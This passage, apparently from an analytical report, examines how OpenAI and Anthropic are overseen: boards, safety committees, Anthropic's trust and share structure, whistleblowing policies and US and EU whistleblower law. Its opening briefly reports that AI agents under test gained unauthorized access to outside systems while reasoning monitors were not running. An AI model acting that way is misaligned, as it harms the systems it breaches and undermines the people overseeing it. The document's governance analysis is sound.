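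A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee's authority also covers the development of models, so it could probably have asked OpenAI to stop the tests, but only if it knew about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee. Either the committee knew and let the tests resume, which would call its judgment into question, or the process failed at the second step, when someone should have told the people with power to act. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the staff who noticed the agents' messages did not understand their significance at the time.

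OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation into the breach. That is sensible, but if the committee had known of the earlier incidents, it would be overseeing an investigation into its own decisions as well as the staff's.

Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Such incidents can happen under quite different governance, and one breach does not prove that a committee is weak. But OpenAI admitted that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. An overseer could have found that out without predicting the attack, by asking which tests the monitors covered.

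OpenAI's directors let its safety framework fall behind both the company's legal obligations and its models. Not For Private Gain also found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it described neither the new corporate structure nor the committee's power to halt a release. It also specified no safeguards for models at the highest level of danger, although OpenAI had already placed its Astra model at that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, and slowed some training in the meantime.

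### The same directors twice

In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. This overlap undermines the nonprofit's most important power, which is to replace the company's directors if they refuse to dismiss a dishonest chief executive. Nearly the same people would have to vote themselves out of office for a decision they had just made. Altman sits on both boards, so he also helps run the body that controls who oversees him.

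Overlap has some advantages, since directors who sit on both boards know the business well and a nonprofit board of outsiders might learn about problems even later. The memorandum requires the shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which can remind them of a conflict of interest but can't give the nonprofit a second opinion.

The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least one more director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. By early September, ten months into that year, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The deadline fell in late October 2026, around the time the company's first annual report on its mission was due. The director requirement and the annual report are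 among the few terms of the memorandum that outsiders can easily check.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. Even so, he left out the reason California insisted on keeping the nonprofit in control.

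### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors. The number of those directors was to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

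Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in October, with a fifth seat empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October.

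Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees became known for work in AI safety. They may well be better than specialists at judging whether an executive is being honest with them, but they will have to rely on others for technical questions, as the former statesmen on Theranos's board did.

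The trust's choices for Anthropic's board have included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment in April. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's choices, left the following month, which put the trust's majority in doubt until someone replaced him. The trust can elect four directors, so it has at most four allies on the board, and fewer when any of those seats is empty.

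Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders collective control of most shareholder votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Holders of ordinary shares share the rest.

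The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 847 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. The founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that would not reduce the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote.

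The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' candidate would win 50.1 to 49.9 even if every other shareholder were opposed. Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their joint vote. If no majority of them agrees, the joint vote is split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so a 60–40 split among ordinary shareholders would also be the overall result. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

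Suppose the trust's four directors want to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other three disagree. With all seven present, the four can dismiss him by one vote. If one of the four sides with the other three, the motion fails by three votes to four, but the trustees could replace that director and try again. Three of the four trustees in office make a majority. If the trustees decide on directors by majority, as they do on new trustees, three people with no financial stake in Anthropic could start the removal of its chief executive.

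That count depends on the trust filling all four of its seats and on no executive holding one of them. Zinner notes that one of the four carries an additional approval requirement. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats on its own. Amodei's sister Daniela is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, so even a routine discussion of the chief executive's conduct could be awkward.

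### Who could overrule the trust?

The trust's critics have long worried that shareholders could take its powers away. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by a critic who obtained an earlier version of the charter from the State of Delaware, found that shareholders could change the trust's powers if enough of them voted to. The critic was slightly reassured that the charter contained nothing worse, but kept most of the original concerns.

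The 2026 structure gives employees other than the founders Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the LTBT. On that reading, the founders cannot overrule it with their 50.1% alone, and employees who trusted the LTBT more than they trusted the founders could protect it.

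In an emergency, Anthropic's employees might well side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Their votes would give them a legal way to support a dismissed chief executive without threatening to resign. They might be right to do so if the trustees had made a mistake. But their votes would be a poor check on a popular leader who had misled the trustees, especially if the evidence was confidential.

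Suppliers could also influence Anthropic. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no general vote. Zinner points out that contracts give suppliers other rights, including some over when Anthropic can draw financing, but there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to apply pressure. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board either, but it still helped reverse the board's decision.

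The share sale did make one check easier to use, though a suit over the balance between profit and the public purpose would still be hard to win. Shareholders now need only $2 million worth of stock to bring one, which is about 22,500 shares at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reports.

### When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework once committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

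That argument is reasonable as a prediction about competition, since the most cautious lab may lose its influence over how others build the technology if it stops. But competitors were always likely to carry on, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would bind Anthropic when keeping it was difficult. It gives the public little protection if it lasts only until competition becomes intense.

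The change is also a good test of the trust, because it altered one of Anthropic's best-known safety commitments. Anthropic consults the trustees before changing the framework, but the board decides. The trustees also receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. There seems to be no public record of what they advised in February. They may have agreed with the company, which would be a legitimate judgment rather than a failure of oversight.

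The trust gained its right to elect four directors that same month, and Narasimhan did not join the board until April. If the trustees disagreed with the new policy, they could have objected in private, resigned, or tried to change the board later, but they could not have vetoed it. Popular AI reports that, according to the securities filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

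Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trustees as independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders, and Anthropic also describes them as advisers to its board and leadership. Because the trustees work part-time and can be seen as a last safeguard, there is good reason to deny them control over the details of company policy. There is less reason to let the company withdraw a central promise without getting their consent or at least publishing their opinion.

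OpenAI's structure is only partly better here. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, so it can't weaken that authority without the state knowing. But OpenAI can also rewrite its safety framework. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower policy to comply with California and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down" because, among other things, it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the highest level of danger. The fuller framework remained in force, but breaking the narrower one is what exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's law.

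### Auditors, staff, lawyers and separate directors

The two labs have nearly opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's committee can stop a particular model, but most of the people behind it also run the company. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the board, but their main power is to replace directors, a drastic response to one bad decision.

| | OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company's directors | Appoints all of them and can remove them | Elects and removes four of seven, with an extra approval needed for one seat |
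| Power over a model's release | Its Safety and Security Committee can halt it | Receives reports beforehand but has no veto |
| Overlap with the company's board | Every nonprofit director except one, as of September 2026 | The trust is a separate body |
| Who could weaken it | The nonprofit's own board, after notice to California | The founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

Both weaknesses would matter less if the overseers had a reliable way to learn what was happening. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in a 2023 paper, *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, that each lab should have an internal audit team that continually assesses how the lab manages risk. The team would give directors a more accurate view of the dangers and could receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would add friction and cost money, that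 it depends on the people who do it, and that there is little empirical evidence that it helps.

The charity study offers some indirect support, since its most consistent results included outside audits and boards that saw a key document in time. The Hugging Face breach is a more specific reason to take the proposal seriously, because an auditor with lists of OpenAI's tests and of its monitors could have discovered that the two did not match and told the SSC. Auditors would be less useful for judgments that leave no records, or for events that develop between audits.

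An internal auditor still works for the company, so overseers also need some staff of their own. OpenAI's nonprofit has an unusually strong right to staff. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably requires, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two sides disagree. But staff on loan from the company would have to return to it, so they might be reluctant to embarrass its executives.

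OpenAI's nonprofit can easily afford to hire its own specialists. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Twenty specialists, at an assumed $1 million each, would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of that. Anthropic's trustees could use a smaller team to question the reports they receive before a release. Even if Anthropic paid for the team, the trustees should choose its staff and decide how long they stay.

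The case for separate lawyers is similar. A company's lawyers represent the company, and in practice they take most of their instructions from its executives. Save the Children's chair never saw some important legal advice, and lawyers at the Southern Baptist Convention helped decide what to keep from the trustees. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. Overseers who think they may have to dismiss someone need independent legal advice before a crisis starts. Outside counsel could have advised OpenAI's former directors to verify Sutskever's memo and prepare an explanation for the staff.

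Separate directors would help most on the SSC, where OpenAI's overlap does the most damage. Adding one more nonprofit-only director would give Kolter an ally but leave the nonprofit's board with much the same majority. Filling most of the SSC's seats with people who have no role at the company would do more good, because the committee can act on a dangerous model without replacing the whole board. These members would know less about the business than the other directors, so they would need the staff's help even more.

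Stronger overseers could also do more harm. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that the guardians of a company's mission will hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. A committee could, for example, hold back a fairly safe model and lose customers to a more reckless competitor. Fried, one of the scholars who raised this risk, does not think OpenAI's restructuring solved the problem. The risk is a serious objection to giving trustees new vetoes, but a much weaker one to giving them auditors, staff and lawyers, because people who can already stop a model or replace a board are more likely to misuse that power if they are badly informed.

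## Can an employee safely report a leader from inside?

Even well-staffed overseers of an AI lab can miss things that only employees see, such as whether the chief executive described a safety test honestly to the board. An employee who notices a problem usually has an internal channel for reporting it. Studies of fraud suggest that employees' reports uncover a lot of it, but that reporting can seriously harm the employee. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that forbid retaliation, but neither policy clearly explains how to take a complaint about the chief executive to an independent director.

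### What tips uncover, and what they cost

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members worked on, from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *fraud red flags and losses* (2026). Employees provided 55% of the tips, and tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audit, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), and internal audit about 15%.

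These figures leave out every fraud that nobody detected, so they don't show what share of all fraud a hotline would catch. They also provide little evidence about leaders, because only 16% of the fraudsters were owners or executives. Most of the others presumably had a superior who could receive a tip and fire them. A chief executive's only superior is the board, which employees rarely meet.

Companies whose employees report more problems internally also seem to get into less trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, as quoted in *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI insiders. Managers at those companies may have heard about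 problems early enough to fix them. That is likelier than reports simply reflecting misconduct, because then the companies with the most reports should have had the most lawsuits. But good management may also lead to both more reports and fewer violations, in which case a new hotline at a badly run company would achieve much less.

The best-known study of what happens to people who expose fraud is by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed more of them than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees the study could identify, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These were large frauds that became public, so the figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary internal complaint, though a complaint against the chief executive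 of a famous company is not an ordinary one.

Reporting internally doesn't guarantee safety. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers, and 95% of those in documented retaliation cases, had first reported inside their company. The 95% figure is high partly because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. It doesn't measure how often internal reporting leads to retaliation, because it leaves out the internal reports that ended without trouble.

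Almost all of this research is about fraud, which is usually easier to investigate than a warning about danger. An embezzler has broken a rule and usually left records. If an engineer thinks a model needs another month of testing and the chief executive disagrees, both may be honest, and an investigator may be unable to tell who is right. A complaint that the chief executive misled the board about a test is closer to fraud, because the test records can show whether the statement was false.

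### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal reporting policy, a three-page document. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains that critics objected to sending complaints through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories began campaigning for other labs to publish their policies. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

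Anthropic published a reporting policy that December, which covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In January, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. Anthropic posted an expanded version of its reporting policy in March (Anthropic, 2026).

The comparison below is based mainly on the January policy from OpenAI (2026) and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets the rules for Anthropic's reporting channel.

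| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services; former employees where EU law requires it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Which safety concerns count | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society | Possible breaches of the safety framework; an unpublished policy covers other misconduct |
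| Anonymity | Yes, through a line that also lets the company reply | Yes, through an outside reporting system |
| Who receives a complaint | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or Security, among others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or at least one executive who does not report to that officer |
| Who investigates executives | No separate procedure | A director receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer; no such rule for the chief executive |
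| When the board hears | At the company's discretion | Every quarter, and promptly if the company substantiates a material safety risk |
| Published results | None | None |

OpenAI's policy is much broader. An employee can use it to report harassment, bribery, a weak safeguard or an unsafe model, without first working out which rule someone broke. If the complaint alleges misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, but if it raises a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are deciding with enough information. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". An intentional violation of its safety policies counts as misconduct, while other noncompliance with its safety framework counts as a safety concern. An employee who sees that a test was skipped may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, and therefore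 which process applies.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the lighter process. It writes that resolving safety concerns takes a lot of context. Most concerns probably are disagreements that colleagues can settle better than an investigator could. The argument is weaker when the concern is that a leader has hidden facts, because discussion only works if the participants know them.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, but under it the company commits to investigate every report promptly and document what it finds. It also promises its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance "whether substantiated or not". If Save the Children UK had followed a rule like that, its trustees would have learned of the complaints against Justin Forsyth in 2012.

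The companies' policies also differ on whether they explicitly cover deceiving outsiders. In a survey recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs explicitly covered misleading statements about AI to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI did not select that option, and its 2026 policy doesn't list such statements among its examples. An OpenAI employee who noticed a gap like the one METR found between Anthropic's public and private risk reports could still raise it, but would have to report it under another category.

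### How outside groups rate the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. AIWI found that it at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the old version, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. The improvements include giving the Compliance team a central role in place of Legal, acknowledging misconduct reports within two business days, and providing an update within 30 days.

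AIWI also found serious gaps. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives, and it gives employees no right to appeal or to take a rejected concern to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy has no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on the written policy.

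The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, and gives Anthropic 0. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It uses public documents and the company's own survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June.

OpenAI's policy lists several teams that can receive a complaint, but no director or board committee, which supports AIWI's view. OpenAI did tell the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that employees could report to a board member or committee, which may explain the high score. But that route is of little use to an employee who has read only the policy, which doesn't mention it. Anthropic's 0 seems slightly harsh given the company's rule about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it is fair with respect to the chief executive.

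The institute's score of 0 for OpenAI on anonymous two-way reporting also seems wrong, since OpenAI's policy describes such a system and the institute gave it 10 the year before. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7. A 0 for the executive channel would then bring it back to 5.4. The scores are too sensitive to single judgments to rank the leading companies, but they show that all of them have large gaps.

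The largest gap is in checking whether the channels work. Every company in the index scored 0 for tracking results such as how long investigations take, how often retaliation follows and whether people who reported were satisfied. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its channel, and it once gave METR some informal information about how staff used it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes regular figures, whereas 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

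Employees may not trust internal reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those willing to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful. But OpenAI and Anthropic could easily answer the criticism by publishing how many people use their channels and how many of them still work there a year later.

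### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a full policy by June 2026. Google DeepMind's staff use Google's public code of conduct and several unpublished internal policies. The Future of Life Institute gave Google an overall score of 5.6, including 10 for an executive channel. That score depends heavily on Google's own description of documents that outsiders can't read.

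Meta's score rose from 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) to 4.7, the largest improvement of any company. Meta makes its whistleblowing policy available to staff and was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. These reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people probably understand the subject well, but they are also among the people a serious complaint is most likely to be about.

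xAI scored 1.0 in both years. In 2025 it reported that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, and that employees could take a complaint to a manager, HR, the legal department or a regulator. It did not list the board.

### A complaint that the chief executive misled the board

Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the model fails the test. A month later the engineer sees notes from a board meeting where the chief executive told the directors it had passed. The engineer can't tell from the test results and the notes whether the chief executive lied or repeated someone else's mistake.

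At OpenAI, the complaint could stop at any of these points:

1. The engineer tells a manager, since OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal discussion first. Managers must pass serious concerns on, but this one might decide that the notes were badly worded and leave it there.
2. The engineer goes to Compliance, which has to decide what kind of complaint it is. If Compliance treats it as a safety concern, there is no formal investigation. The reviewers could conclude that the right people had approved the model and close the matter.
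3. Compliance treats it as misconduct and looks for an investigator without a conflict of interest. The teams that OpenAI names as typical investigators all work for a company the chief executive runs, and the policy doesn't specify when to bring in outsiders.
4. The investigator finds that the statement was false and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. For a chief executive that should mean the board, but the policy doesn't say so.
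5. Nobody tells the independent directors. OpenAI "may" notify its Audit Committee of misconduct, and it refers safety concerns to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

The engineer would have one good argument in OpenAI's own terms. A safety review is meant to find out whether the right decision makers have sufficient information, and directors who heard a false test result did not. A conscientious reviewer would have to tell them the result was false. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that its investigators could look into senior management, and hire outside experts, without asking for approval. If this holds in practice, the third point is less of a danger than the policy suggests.

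Anthropic's rules create a different set of obstacles:

1. The engineer has to show that the false statement could be a breach of the safety framework. That is fairly easy if it appeared in a Risk Report, the assessment of its models that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the chief executive made it in passing, the engineer may have to use the broader policy, whose text outsiders can't see.
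2. The complaint goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves each Risk Report together with the chief executive and may have approved this one. The engineer can choose another executive instead, but that person probably answers to the chief executive.
3. Whoever receives the complaint has to arrange an investigation of the chief executive, and the framework doesn't specify who would carry it out.
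4. The company concludes that the complaint is unsubstantiated, or that the safety risk is not material. Its duty to notify the board promptly then doesn't apply.
5. The directors see the complaint in a quarterly update, perhaps three months later and perhaps as one line in a list. The framework doesn't require anyone to tell the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can replace most of the directors.

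The engineer could improve the odds by naming the Responsible Scaling Officer in the complaint as well, because at least one director would then have to receive it. But that director does not have to be independent of management. Under the policy Anthropic published in December 2025, complaints about the officer went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is a director and the chief executive's sister.

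Anthropic has a second way for the truth to come out. It shares its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that a test result was wrong. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must also send the board and the trustees the internal feedback on each report. When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, the board and the trustees must approve the report themselves, so they have more reason to read that feedback closely. This works only for claims in a report, because nobody circulates what the chief executive tells directors privately.

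For this complaint, Anthropic's rules look somewhat better, mainly because its directors should eventually hear that someone complained. OpenAI's rules would be better for an employee whose concern doesn't fit a safety framework. At both companies, the complaint would probably pass through people whose careers depend on the person it accuses. Ilya Sutskever avoided that problem in 2023 by sending his memo about Sam Altman straight to the independent directors, but he was a director himself and knew them.

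Anonymity would protect the engineer less than it seems to. If six people knew the test result and only two had seen the meeting notes, the chief executive would have a short list of suspects as soon as an investigator asked about either one. Retaliation could then be a dull assignment or a poor review, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary management. OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, but the examples it gives are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces, not complaints about false test results.

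## What does the law protect when an employee goes outside the company?

An engineer who thinks the chief executive misled the board about a safety test could bypass the company's channels and tell a government agency, a member of Congress or a reporter. The engineer's legal protection would depend on where they work, whom they tell and, in most places, whether anyone broke a law.

### Dangers that break no law

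The United States has no general whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees.

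Protecting employees who report lawbreaking works reasonably well for fraud, which is always illegal, but badly for AI, because a company can often take a serious risk with a model without breaking any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter. They added that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

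The argument for protecting only reports of illegal acts is that a court can decide whether a company broke a rule, but competent engineers often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a company should be able to dismiss an employee whose judgment is poor. Laws that protect warnings about danger try to deal with these problems by requiring the employee to have reasonable grounds and by setting a minimum level of danger.

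### California's SB 53

California has the most specific law in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a violation of any law.

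A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Hugging Face breach apparently caused far less damage than that. But the test is what could foreseeably happen, so an employee who had warned about the agents beforehand could have argued that they were capable of much worse.

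The definition of a covered employee includes only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill protected any employee, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who tests models for hacking ability probably qualifies, but a product manager who overhears the same false assurance to the board probably doesn't.

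The narrow definition matters less when a company has broken the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report legal violations, and SB 53 preserves that protection for people who are not covered employees. SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A broken safety promise can therefore be a legal violation that any employee may report. OpenAI has two safety policies, however, and this applies to the narrower one, which it wrote to comply with the law.

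Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send each person who reports a monthly update. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. OpenAI's own policy lets the company decide whether to tell directors about a safety concern, but the law removes that choice for reports made through this channel. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it, but that person's deputies still do. At Anthropic, a complaint about the chief executive would go to his sister, who is a director.

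An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise stay silent. The company can't suspend that order by appealing. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights.

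Protecting the employee doesn't guarantee that the report will achieve anything. SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties for violations and pass reports to lawmakers and other agencies, but it doesn't give the office power to halt a dangerous model. By contrast, the laboratory regulator that Erika Cheung wrote to about Theranos could inspect the company and revoke its certificate.

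### Europe, New York and the securities rule

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and former staff, and it applies through each member state's law. It covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, even if they don't plainly break it. If a company punishes someone after a report, the company has to prove that it had another reason.

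The AI Act also makes some reckless risks illegal by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. An employee can report to the EU's AI Office through its own whistleblowing channel. But an engineer in San Francisco would have trouble using a European country's employment law against an American employer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower provision. The state's general labor law fills much of that gap. It protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who tell a public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell the employer first. The labor law doesn't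 require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths, so an engineer in New York may be better protected than one doing the same work in California.

The main securities rule, Rule 21F-17, forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that an agreement can break the rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. This matters because an employee may obey an unenforceable agreement for fear of a lawsuit.

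A separate law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. Employees of a company such as Anthropic gain this protection when the company lists on a stock market. Both the rule and the act mainly concern deceiving investors, so they help an AI safety whistleblower only if the company also misled investors about the danger.

### The bills in Congress

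The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced by the Republican Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties, would create a federal protection for AI workers. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

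A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response in its defense. Someone who went to a regulator before the company had time to respond might have no failure to report. Gitau and colleagues recommend removing the phrase, which would bring the bill closer to the standard for government employees.

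The bill also doesn't clearly include equity in back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and a court excludes it, double back pay for a lost year would be about $557,000, no more than the engineer would have earned.

The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action after the bill's referral to a committee in May 2025, although 22 groups had written to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

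A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues think Grassley's are stronger. On 9 October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The Commission polices deceptive business practices, so this bill might help an employee whose company had broken a public promise about safety.

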